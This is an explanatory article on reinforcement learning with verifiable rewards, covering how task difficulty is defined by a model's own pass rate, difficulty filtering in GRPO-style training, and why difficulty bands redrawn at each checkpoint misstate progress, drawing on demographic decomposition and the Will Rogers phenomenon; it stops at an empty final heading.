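# Measuring a model's progress when task difficulty is defined by its own pass rate

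## Pass rates, difficulty bands and why training uses them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the right ones more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming best because their answers are easy to check, but developers have also extended it to longer tasks such as fixing bugs in real software. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, which modified the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback by replacing the scoring model, trained on human preferences, with a function that checks answers.

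The people who run such training need to know how hard each task is, and most of them judge this by how often the model itself fails the task. This measure is easy to obtain and works well for running the training. But it gives the same task a different difficulty whenever the model changes, which matters when someone uses it to report progress.

### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose a model has to find how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 7 but not by 11. The training system asks it for eight separate solutions, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Three end in 130, which is correct, four end in a wrong number, and one runs on until the system cuts it off. A checker compares each final number with the stored answer and gives a reward of 1 to the three correct solutions and 0 to the other five.

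The policy is the model, viewed as a rule that produces attempts at a task, and a rollout is one complete attempt. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. The rollout budget is the limit that cut off the eighth solution. It may be set in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or, for a model that uses tools, in steps.

A model's pass rate depends partly on its rollout budget. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, stops every rollout at 20,480 tokens. Its developers noticed that the usual penalty for exceeding the limit also punished reasoning that was sound but long. When they left the cut-off rollouts out of the update, their model's score on AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition, rose from 30% to 36%. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists problems that were "effectively impossible under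 the current rollout budget" among the usual causes of stalled training. A larger budget might make some of them solvable. Two pass rates quoted for the same model on the same problem may therefore have been measured under different conditions.

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, give the standard definition. For a problem x and a policy at training moment t, the pass rate is

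p_t(x) = the probability that V(x, y) = 1, where y is a rollout from that policy

and V is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. Nobody can observe this probability directly. The training system estimates it by drawing G rollouts and taking the share that pass. Three passes out of eight give an estimate of 0.375. Current-policy difficulty is one minus the pass rate, 1 − p_t(x), so here it comes to 0.625. Eight rollouts can produce only nine different values, and the estimate is rough. Li and colleagues used 32 rollouts per problem when they wanted to study difficulty, and eight during most of their training experiments, where computing cost was the constraint.

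*HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt's difficulty relative to what the policy can do at the time. Its algorithm computes the error rate in each group of rollouts and treats the prompt as hard when that rate exceeds 0.5.

A difficulty band is a group of tasks whose difficulty lies in a stated range. Li and colleagues use five overlapping bands. The easiest holds problems with 5 to 7 correct rollouts out of eight, the medium band 3 to 5, and the hardest 1 to 3. The divisibility problem, with three correct, falls into the medium band, the moderately hard one (2 to 4) and the hardest one. Under the cut-off in *HTPO*, it counts as hard. Because these labels are conventions, a result for "hard tasks" means little unless the reader knows which definition of "hard" was used.

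### Why a divided group teaches the most

Training systems draw several rollouts per problem because the most common family of algorithms learns by comparing them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the original, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the example, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77.

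Suppose instead that all eight solutions are wrong. Every reward then equals the mean of 0, so no rollout scores above or below the others. The same happens when all eight are correct, except that the mean is 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls such groups silent.

A silent group can still affect the update, because many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, a term that pulls the policy back towards an earlier copy of itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the penalty's effect by training only on 190 competition problems that a small mathematics model had either solved in all 512 rollouts or failed in all 512. The reward signal vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. *DAPO* leaves the penalty out, so its silent groups contribute nothing.

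If the rollouts are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group pass or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. A reward that is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest at p = 0.5.

| Pass rate p | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Chance that a group of eight is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.048 | 66% |
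| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.090 | 43% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.188 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.8% |

The waste can be large. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that a policy with the same pass rates would get no signal from 44% of the problems with groups of eight attempts, and from 17% with groups of 64.

They also proved that the size of an update depends on the split between correct and wrong rollouts. If k of G rollouts are correct, the GRPO update for that problem equals a direction pointing from the wrong rollouts towards the correct ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. With eight rollouts, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 if one is correct, and zero if all are correct or all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which squares the multiplier.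 Averaged over large groups, the squared multiplier becomes p(1 − p). Both multipliers are largest when half the rollouts are correct. The update also depends on how the correct rollouts differ from the wrong ones, which varies between problems, so a model may still learn little from an evenly split problem.

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also find that the signal is strongest at a 50% pass rate, but they use other arguments. One is to count the pairs of one success and one failure in a group. A group split four to four contains 16 such pairs, while a group split one to seven contains only 7. They call a 50% pass rate a target for the signal, not the best curriculum overall.

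Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) state in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that the distance between the starting policy and the best policy training could reach is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate and β is the strength of the KL penalty. This formula works as an approximation when β is large. But at β = 0.04, the setting in *DeepSeekMath*, it peaks at about 78 for a pass rate of one half, while their exact expression gives about 12 there and peaks at a pass rate near 0.04. A safer reason to train on tasks with middling pass rates is that GRPO can compare rollouts only when they receive different rewards.

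### Filtering tasks while training runs

Online difficulty filtering applies this during training. In the version that Bae and colleagues illustrate, the system draws a problem, generates a group of rollouts with the current policy, and keeps the problem if its estimated pass rate is between 0.25 and 0.75, which means two to six correct out of eight rollouts. Otherwise it discards the group. It keeps drawing problems until the batch is full, then updates the policy and starts again. The divisibility problem, with three correct rollouts out of eight, is kept. After some hundreds of updates, the policy may solve it seven times out of eight, and the filter will then drop it.

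Bae and colleagues compared several pass-rate windows on a model with 3 billion parameters, averaging scores over five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO without a filter reached 26.3%. Removing only the groups whose rollouts all passed or all failed gave 27.3%, and keeping pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 gave 30.1%. Filters that removed only easy problems or only hard ones did worse than no filter. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3 to 0.7 window raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%. Scores on one of the five benchmarks moved in steps of a single problem out of thirty, so the small differences between neighbouring windows mean little. Narrow windows also take more compute, because the system must generate and discard many rollouts before it fills a batch.

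*DAPO* uses the mildest filter, discarding only groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail, and credits it with a rise from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024. However, in the experiments of *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), which used groups of eight, the same filter held accuracy back after about 75 training steps and added more than 25% to the computing time of each step. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that, with a fixed group size, this kind of filter keeps discarding problems that the policy rarely solves, which may be the ones at the edge of its ability. It instead samples more rollouts on these problems until one succeeds.

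Some developers filter between stages of training instead of at every step. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model for reasoning about sound, keeps questions that the model's previous iteration answered correctly 3 to 6 times out of 8. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) keeps tasks with pass rates from 1/8 to 6/8 before reinforcement learning starts, then filters the remaining data again with checkpoints from the run. The ZAYA1-8B developers also refilter with the current policy, removing problems that have become too easy.

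### Choosing tasks is a different job from measuring progress

Difficulty for the current policy is the right quantity for choosing what to train on next. The signal from a problem depends on whether this policy's next few rollouts will have different outcomes, and a teacher's opinion of the problem or another model's record on it helps only to the extent that it predicts this. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* that current difficulty should also determine how many rollouts to run on each problem, and that both decisions need fresh estimates because the set of problems the policy can solve keeps changing.

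Bae and colleagues compared fresh pass-rate estimates with old ones. Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 29.8% with a window of 0.2 to 0.8 and pass rates from the policy in training. When they selected the data once, before training, the model averaged 28.4% with pass rates from a larger outside model (a reference policy) and 26.3% with pass rates from its own starting checkpoint. The 26.3% result was no better than GRPO without a filter.

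Knowing the current difficulty of each problem is not enough to decide which band to train on. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using several methods and running each three times. Training on the medium band throughout gave a test accuracy of 64.5%, about the same as training with no selection (64.4%). A curriculum that moved in stages to problems with 2 to 4 correct rollouts out of eight reached 65.9%, but fell to 64.1% after a further move to problems with 1 to 3 correct. An easy-to-hard order fixed before training reached 65.2%, even though its difficulty ratings were out of date by the end. Although the gaps are small and the model is tiny, the medium band, where the signal argument is strongest, did not produce the best final model.

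Li and colleagues could make that comparison only because they scored every version on the same unfiltered test problems. Zhu and colleagues' method steers groups of rollouts towards a 50% pass rate, but they too judged the resulting models on fixed tests, AIME 2025 and the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Filtering tasks requires only a policy's current results, but measuring improvement requires comparable results from two points in time.

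Bae and colleagues took the batches that their filter had selected during training and measured how difficult several models found them. For the policy in training, average difficulty stayed at about 0.5 throughout, which shows that the filter worked as designed. For both the checkpoint from before training and the one from after it, the later batches were harder than the earlier ones. To find out whether the policy had improved, they used the benchmarks.

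Published results sometimes combine the two jobs. A developer may sort tasks into easy, medium and hard by the policy's own pass rates, as the filter does, and then report accuracy in each band at successive checkpoints. What can a reader conclude about the policy if accuracy on hard tasks stays at 20% from one checkpoint to the next, or rises from 20% to 30%?

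## Why bands redrawn at each checkpoint cannot show improvement

If a developer uses moving bands, which re-sort the tasks by difficulty at each checkpoint, a reader can conclude very little from accuracy on hard tasks, whether it stays at 20% or rises to 30%. "Hard tasks" can refer to a different set of tasks at each checkpoint, and the sorting rule limits how far the accuracy can move. Frozen bands keep the tasks they had at one chosen checkpoint, so accuracy on them can take any value between 0 and 1.

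### The mean cannot leave its band

Suppose a band holds every task whose current pass rate lies between l and u. The band's accuracy is the average of those pass rates, so it also lies between l and u. This is true at every checkpoint, so the band's accuracy can never change by more than u − l. If "hard" means a pass rate of at most one third, accuracy on hard tasks can't exceed one third, however strong the policy is. If a policy passes every task more than a third of the time, it has no hard tasks, and its accuracy on them is undefined.

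Li and colleagues trained on their medium band throughout, so accuracy on the problems used for each update had to stay within the band's limits of 37.5% and 62.5%, whatever the policy learned. Meanwhile, test accuracy rose by about three percentage points from its starting value to its best.

Li and colleagues also kept frozen sets for their staged curriculum. Before training, they used the starting model's pass rates to pick 128 problems for each band, and they held these problems out of the training data. The starting model solved each problem in the hardest band's set between 12.5% and 37.5% of the time. When one run reached that band, the policy's accuracy on the set was 52%. Accuracy on a band redrawn at that point with the same limits could not have exceeded 37.5%. After another 100 updates, accuracy on the frozen set had dropped to 45%, consistent with the setback in the test results.

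When a band is redrawn at each checkpoint, its accuracy stays between the cutoffs, but it can rise within that range because the policy has become worse. Suppose one task has a pass rate of 20%, three have pass rates of 50%, and tasks below one third count as hard. Only the first task is hard, so accuracy on hard tasks is 20%. If a bad update lowers the other three to 33%, all four tasks are hard, and accuracy on hard tasks rises to about 30%.

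### Six tasks that all improve

In this example, six tasks have pass rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the bands are divided at 1/3 and 2/3. Training then raises every pass rate by 0.1. The developer knows the pass rates exactly, so there is no sampling noise.

| Band | Before | Mean | After, moving bands | Mean | After, frozen bands | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.30 |
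| Medium | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Easy | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.90 |

When the bands are frozen, the pass rate in each one rises by 0.10, which matches the model's actual improvement. When the bands are redrawn at each checkpoint, the pass rate stays the same for hard tasks, falls for medium tasks and rises slightly for easy tasks.

This happens because two tasks crossed a cut. The task that went from 0.3 to 0.4 had the highest pass rate in the hard band and now has the lowest in the medium band. Losing it lowers the hard band's mean by exactly as much as the remaining task's progress raises it, and gaining it lowers the medium band's mean. The task that went from 0.6 to 0.7 affects the medium and easy bands in the same way.

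If the example is reversed, so that every pass rate falls by 0.1, accuracy on medium tasks rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Every band can also decline while every task improves. If the pass rates of five tasks rise from 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90 to 0.22, 0.36, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.92, the hard mean falls from 0.25 to 0.22, the medium mean from 0.625 to 0.50, and the easy mean from 0.90 to 0.81. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

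A flat accuracy curve is evidence that learning has stalled when difficulty labels are fixed, but not when bands are redrawn at each checkpoint, because accuracy in a redrawn band can stay flat while the model keeps learning at full speed. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make sequences of decisions, has fixed labels set by its designers. Its developers trained a separate policy for each combination of task and difficulty with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and recovered the learning curves of 126 of the 148 policies. Between 500,000 and 2 million training steps, average success rose from 0.44 to 0.68 on easy tasks, from 0.22 to 0.34 on medium ones, from 0.17 to 0.24 on hard ones and from 0.14 to 0.21 on expert ones. The hard and expert averages hardly moved during the last 500,000 steps, which is evidence that learning had stalled at those levels, since the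 labels had not changed.

### Where the overall gain goes

The average over all six tasks rose from 0.50 to 0.60, and this gain must appear somewhere in the banded figures. Write w_b for the share of all tasks that are in band b, and m_b for the mean pass rate there. The overall mean is M = Σ w_b m_b, and between two checkpoints it changes by

ΔM = Σ w̄_b Δm_b + Σ m̄_b Δw_b

where Δ stands for the later value minus the earlier one and a bar for the average of the two. The sum containing Δm_b is the within-band part, due to changes in the bands' accuracies. The sum containing Δw_b is the composition part, due to tasks changing bands. The formula is exact, because the cross terms cancel when one multiplies out the products.

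The method comes from demography. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces it to a 1955 article by Evelyn Kitagawa. It measures, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from their different age distributions.

For the moving bands in the six-task example the calculation runs as follows.

| Band | w̄ | Δm | w̄ × Δm | m̄ | Δw | m̄ × Δw |
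|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | −0.167 | −0.033 |
| Medium | 0.333 | −0.050 | −0.017 | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.417 | +0.033 | +0.014 | 0.817 | +0.167 | +0.136 |
| Total | | | −0.003 | | | +0.103 |

When bands are redrawn at each checkpoint, the improvement comes entirely from tasks moving between bands, which a table of accuracy by band doesn't show. Changes in accuracy within the bands slightly reduce it. With frozen bands, each band keeps the same share of tasks, so changes in accuracy within the bands account for the full 0.10 improvement.

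Kitagawa also described a version that separates the interaction between the two kinds of change. Weighted by starting values, it gives −0.006 for change within bands, +0.100 for composition and +0.006 for the interaction. The choice of version makes no practical difference here.

When bands move, the within-band and composition parts of a change can't be read in the usual way. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, reports that deaths fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025, with a within-band part of −8.01 and a composition part of +0.45. Its bands are ranges of birthweight, and babies are assigned to them without regard to survival, so the within-band part is a reasonable measure of how risk changed for babies of a given weight. Moving difficulty bands sort tasks by the outcome itself,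 so the improvement appears in the composition part. An analyst who dismissed that part as a change of mix, as demographers usually do, would discard the whole improvement.

Even in medicine, the composition part can be a real finding. In *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, Bergeron-Boucher, Oeppen and colleagues (2019) applied the method to two Danish regions whose five-year breast cancer survival differed by 4.14 percentage points. They attributed 26.5% of the gap to a worse mix of stages at diagnosis in the region with lower survival. The worse mix is a disadvantage to patients, but it calls for different remedies than a gap in survival between patients diagnosed at the same stage.

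Vaupel and Canudas Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* separates change in a population's average into direct change in the characteristic of interest and change in the population's make-up. The cleanest check for tasks is to treat each of the six as its own band. Every share then stays at one sixth, so the whole 0.10 is direct change. It counts as change in make-up only when someone groups the tasks by pass rate.

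Oaxaca and Sierminska note that Kitagawa's method needs only proportions and rates, not individual records. A reader can therefore apply it to a published table of moving bands if the developer reports both the number of tasks and the accuracy in each band, and if the pool of tasks has not changed.

### Progress that moving bands still reveal

When the pool is fixed, the number of tasks in each band is itself informative. The six tasks start with two in each band and end with one hard, two medium and three easy. The number with a pass rate above 1/3 has therefore risen from four to five, and the number above 2/3 from two to three.

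The number of problems in one band cannot show by itself whether a model has improved. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 training problems through an ordinary GRPO run, and the number in their medium band fell from 270 to 160. The problems that left the band could have become either easier or harder for the model. The average pass rate over all 1,495 problems rose from 0.655 to 0.798, which shows that the model improved. The net change also does not show how many problems entered and left the band, and most of the 160 had started outside it.

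Counts are also coarse, because they only place the overall mean between Σ w_b l_b and Σ w_b u_b, where l_b and u_b are the limits of band b. For the six tasks, that range moves from 0.33–0.67 to 0.44–0.78. The two ranges overlap, so the counts suggest a higher mean but don't prove it. If every pass rate had risen by only 0.03, no task would have crossed a cut and no count would have changed. But the moving bands would then have held the same tasks as the frozen ones, and each would correctly have shown a gain of 0.03. Moving bands mislead only when tasks cross a cut, and more tasks usually cross when the checkpoints are further apart.

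Some systems assign bands from a smoothed pass rate instead of the latest one. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method that gives less weight to successes on very easy and very hard problems, uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new measurement with the older ones. The limits l and u then apply to the smoothed values, which can lag behind the current ones. If a task's pass rate climbs by 0.01 per measurement and each new measurement gets a weight of 0.1, the smoothed value settles about 0.09 below the true one. A band's current accuracy can therefore exceed u while the policy is learning fast and drop back when learning slows, even though the policy has not gotten worse.

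A developer can instead define bands by rank, without fixed limits, calling the third of tasks with the lowest pass rates hard, the next third medium and the rest easy. If no task gets worse, the mean pass rate of the hard band cannot fall, because the pass rate at each rank is at least as high as before. In the six-task example, the order of the tasks never changes, so rank bands show the correct gain of 0.10 in every band.

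When tasks overtake one another, a rise in a band's mean pass rate still reflects real improvement, but the band no longer contains the same tasks. Suppose training raises the pass rates of the two hardest tasks from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.9 and doesn't change the other four. The hardest third now consists of the tasks at 0.4 and 0.6. Its mean has risen from 0.20 to 0.50, although neither of these tasks has improved. The mean of the two tasks that did improve has risen from 0.20 to 0.85. The easiest third's mean rises by 0.10, although neither of the tasks that began there has improved.

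These errors have a fixed direction for each band. The hardest third at any checkpoint has the lowest mean of any group of that size, so its gain can never exceed the gain on the tasks that started out hardest. The easiest third's gain is always at least as large as the gain on the tasks that started out easiest. A higher mean for the hardest third shows that the policy's lowest pass rates have risen, which may be worth knowing, but it does not measure how much the policy has improved on the tasks it used to fail.

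### When the pool changes with the policy

The number of prompts in each band stops being informative once the pool adapts to the policy. *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes a training method that prefers to replay prompts whose pass rate lies between two thresholds. Among the replayed prompts, the medium band will look full at every checkpoint until such prompts run short. The method then samples from the whole dataset instead, so the mix of difficulties may shift abruptly without a corresponding change in the policy.

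In *CLPO*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) change the tasks as well as how they are selected. Their system sorts the problems in each batch by the current policy's accuracy, with cutoffs that approach 1/3 and 2/3 as the number of rollouts per problem grows. With the four rollouts they normally use, a problem is hard if at most one is correct and medium if two are. The policy then simplifies hard problems and rewords medium ones, keeping the original answers. Training rewards each rewrite according to the difference between the policy's accuracy on the new version and on the old. If fewer problems count as hard in a pool that includes these rewrites, the policy may have become better at solving problems or better at making them easy. Zhang and colleagues made their final comparison on eight fixed benchmarks, where their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.25, which was 7.75 points higher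 than the same model trained with DAPO.

In the limiting case, a system adjusts every problem until the policy solves it half the time. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) similarly adjusts difficulty to the current model. If the adjustment worked perfectly, every problem would sit in the medium band at every checkpoint, and the counts, the means and the overall accuracy would never change. A pass rate depends on both the policy and the task, so pass rates alone cannot show whether the policy got stronger or the tasks got easier unless one of the two stays fixed.

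### Stage migration in cancer statistics

A closely related problem has been known in medicine for decades. In *The Will Rogers phenomenon*, Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Doctors sort such patients into stages by tumour size, affected lymph nodes and any metastases (spread to other parts of the body). Six-month survival was higher for the 1977 patients in each of the three main stages.

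These patients had also undergone many new kinds of scan, which revealed metastases that doctors would previously have missed. Patients with silent metastases moved from a good stage to a bad one. Their prospects were worse than those of other patients in the good stage but better than those of other patients in the bad stage, so survival rose in both stages although no individual outcome changed. The phenomenon's name comes from a joke attributed to the entertainer Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

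Survival was also higher for the 1977 patients as a whole, which reclassification cannot cause. Feinstein and colleagues also found a "zero-time shift", meaning that survival time started at a more favourable point for the later group. When they grouped patients by symptoms, which new scans could not alter, the earlier and later patients had similar survival.

The same thing happens to a policy's results when the definition of "hard" changes. If the policy stays as it was at the start of the six-task example and the cut between hard tasks and all others rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the task with a pass rate of 0.4 becomes hard. The mean of the hard tasks rises from 0.20 to 0.27, and the mean of the others rises from 0.65 to 0.73. Both rise because 0.4 lies between the two original means. Jones, Mocny and Wilson give a condition under which several such moves, made in any order, raise both averages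 at every step.

When bands are redrawn at each checkpoint, the cutoffs stay fixed while the tasks' pass rates change. A task that improves enough to cross a cutoff tends to lower the average of both the band it leaves and the band it joins, which conceals real progress. In the lung cancer data, the boundary moved while outcomes stayed the same, which created the appearance of progress. Neither error changes the total over a fixed group. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a critique of a quality standard for lung cancer surgery, makes this point about patients. More thorough examination of lymph nodes raises survival in each stage by moving patients between stages, but it cannot raise survival in the whole cohort this way. The corresponding figure for a policy is its accuracy over a fixed pool of tasks.

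### Correction with a transition matrix

Stander and Stander (2020), in *A simple method for correcting for the Will Rogers phenomenon*, propose a way to compare groups when the classification rules change. They illustrate it with 3,147 breast cancer patients whom an earlier study had staged under both an old and a new edition of the staging rules.

| Stage | Patients, old rules | Five-year survival | Patients, new rules | Five-year survival |
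|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 706 | 96.9% | 706 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 1,553 | 82.9% | 1,230 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 531 | 50.6% | 854 | 59.0% |
| 4 | 357 | 14.4% | 357 | 12.6% |

The new rules moved 323 patients from stage 2 to stage 3 because the cancer had reached four or more lymph nodes in the armpit. They also moved 20 patients between stages 3 and 4. Overall survival is necessarily the same under both editions, at 72.8%. Kitagawa's formula splits this zero change into about +3.1 percentage points from changes in survival within stages and −3.1 from the change in how patients are distributed across stages.

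A transition matrix has a row for each old stage, showing the share of its patients who fall in each new stage. Of the old stage 2 patients, 79% stayed in stage 2 and 21% moved to stage 3. To correct a later result, we multiply the survival in each new stage by the matching share and add the products. The sum is the expected survival for the old stage, which we can compare with its earlier survival.

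Stander and Stander try this on an invented study in which later patients, staged by the new rules, have survival rates of 85% in stage 2 and 52% in stage 3. The corrected stage 2 figure is 0.792 × 85 + 0.208 × 52 = 78.1%, which is 4.8 points below the old 82.9%. Comparing the uncorrected 85% with the old figure would instead show a gain of 2.1 points.

The correction assumes that people who change groups do as well as the average member of the group they join. This is doubtful, because the phenomenon arises precisely when they differ from that average. The restaging can test the correction. It changed no patient's outcome, so the corrected change should be zero in every stage. For the survival figures in the table, the method gives −2.4 points for stage 2, +6.7 for stage 3 and +0.8 for stage 4.

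For the six tasks, the matrix moves half of the hard tasks to medium and half of the medium tasks to easy, and keeps all the easy tasks in place. With the moving-band means of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.83, the corrected gains are +0.125 for hard tasks, +0.142 for medium and +0.033 for easy. The true gain in each band is 0.10, which is exactly the average of the corrected gains. On a fixed pool, the method always recovers the overall gain because multiplying the old counts by the matrix gives the new counts, but it can assign parts of that gain to the wrong bands.

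Stander and Stander say that the exact calculation requires enough information to classify new cases under the old system. Historians of medicine seldom have this, so they may have to estimate the matrix or ask experts for one. A developer who has run the same tasks at two checkpoints can look up each task's original band and average its new results there. This frozen-band comparison needs no assumption about the tasks that moved. The matrix is useful mainly to an outside reader who has counts of the tasks that moved from each band to each other band, but not the results for individual tasks.

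## How far tasks move between bands during training

How much moving bands mislead depends on how often tasks cross a cutoff. Li and colleagues counted the crossings in the GRPO run where they tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems. The run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, for one pass over all 7,473 training problems. They chose the tracked problems to have the same spread of starting pass rates as the full set. They drew 32 new rollouts for every tracked problem at each of 14 checkpoints, the first taken before training.

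### The medium band turns over while the ranking holds

As the mean pass rate rose from 0.655 to 0.798, the medium band (pass rates from 0.375 to 0.625) shrank from 270 problems to 160. Of those 160, only 56 had been in the band at the start, and the other 104 had moved into it during training. Comparing accuracy on medium problems at the start and the end would therefore compare two mostly different sets of problems.

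Yet the problems stayed in roughly the same order of difficulty. Li and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Training step | Rank correlation with starting pass rates | Starting medium problems still in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 | 59% |
| 500 | 0.85 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 27% |
| 7,473 | 0.81 | 21% |

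Most of the turnover came early. After 100 steps, just over 1% of the run, 41% of the medium problems had already left the band, so even checkpoints that are close together may not compare the same tasks. Only three of the 270 problems were in the band at every checkpoint, and 216 of the 267 that left returned at least once. Some of this movement is sampling noise, because even with 32 rollouts, a problem near a cutoff can land on either side of it.

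Noise affects the study's count of reversals even more. Li and colleagues measured the change in each problem's pass rate between consecutive checkpoints, ignored changes smaller than a threshold, and counted a reversal whenever two successive remaining changes had opposite signs. With the main threshold of 0.125 (four of 32 rollouts), 53% of problems reversed at least once. The share was 87% with a threshold of 0.0625 and 5% with 0.25. For a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5, the difference between two sets of 32 rollouts from an unchanged policy has a standard deviation of 0.125, equal to the main threshold. The 53% is therefore a poor estimate of how many problems the policy learned and then partly forgot. Even the 5% may include some noise, because a single measurement that is too low by chance produces both a fall and a rise.

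Between the first and last checkpoints, pass rates changed by an average of 0.158 per problem, counting rises and falls alike, while the mean pass rate rose by 0.142. Falls therefore made up only about 5% of the total change, and the rises varied in size from problem to problem.

### How a band can empty without any task changing rank

A band can lose all its original members during training without lowering the rank correlation between pass rates before and after, because that correlation depends only on the order of the tasks. Suppose training multiplies every task's odds of success by four, so that a pass rate of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) becomes 0.8 (4 to 1). Tasks that began in the band from 0.375 to 0.625 end between 0.71 and 0.87, and tasks that began between 0.13 and 0.29 replace them. The rank correlation is still exactly 1 because the tasks remain in the same order.

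*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives an equation that makes this pattern unsurprising. For an idealised form of training, a task's pass rate p changes at the speed

dp/dt = (1/β) · p(1 − p) · ω(p)

where t is training time, β sets how close each new policy must stay to the one before, and ω(p) is the weight that the algorithm gives to a task with pass rate p. An equivalent statement is that each step adds ω(p)/β to the logarithm of the task's odds. With GRPO's advantages, ω(p) works out at 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the speed is √(p(1 − p))/β. This is greatest at p = 0.5, which means that tasks in the middle of the range move fastest and a medium band loses its members soonest. The speed also depends on nothing except p, so a task that starts behind another can never overtake it.

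In real training, a policy learns some tasks faster than others with the same pass rate, and training on one task changes its results on the rest. The GSM8K run used each problem only once, so updates on other problems must have caused most of the change in a problem's pass rate. These effects, together with sampling noise, would explain why the correlation was 0.81 rather than 1.

Frozen bands mostly keep their relative meaning because the order of tasks largely survives training. The set that was hard for the starting policy will usually still be harder than the set that was medium. But pass rates change, so the labels are reliable only for the starting checkpoint. Most of the 270 problems that were medium at the start were no longer medium by step 500. The membership of moving bands can change almost completely even while the correlation stays high.

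Tasks can change bands even when the bands are very broad. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, took 15,470 problems that the model GPT-5-nano had failed at least once and gave them to another model, gpt-oss-120b, with eight rollouts each. With the problems and the length limit unchanged, 32.3% moved between three groups: never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. That figure compares two separate models, so it doesn't measure turnover within a training run. With eight rollouts, some problems will also switch between "sometimes" and "always" by chance.

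### An outdated curriculum that still trained well

Li and colleagues also measured how outdated their difficulty ratings became during training. These ratings came from the starting policy and set the order of a fixed easy-to-hard curriculum. At six points, the team measured the current policy's pass rates on the next 500 scheduled problems, which it had not yet trained on in that run.

| Training step | Mean pass rate at the start | Mean pass rate now | Average change per problem, up or down |
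|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.040 |
| 2,500 | 0.852 | 0.942 | 0.109 |
| 3,500 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.156 |
| 4,500 | 0.610 | 0.728 | 0.146 |
| 5,500 | 0.399 | 0.557 | 0.186 |
| 6,500 | 0.136 | 0.154 | 0.071 |

At step 5,500 the schedule's target was problems with a 40% pass rate, but by then the policy solved those problems 56% of the time. The gaps are widest in the middle of the range and small at both ends, as the equation for p would suggest, although the rows also differ in how long the policy had trained. The pass rate on the hardest problems had barely changed by step 6,500.

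Despite this, the fixed order beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.8 percentage points with each of the three random seeds. The margin deserves little weight because it compares the best test accuracy from each run, selected afterwards. But the old ratings did not seriously hurt accuracy, probably because an easy-to-hard schedule uses only the order of the problems, which lasts through training. A filter that keeps problems with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75 depends on the pass rates themselves, which go out of date.

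### How estimators follow the policy

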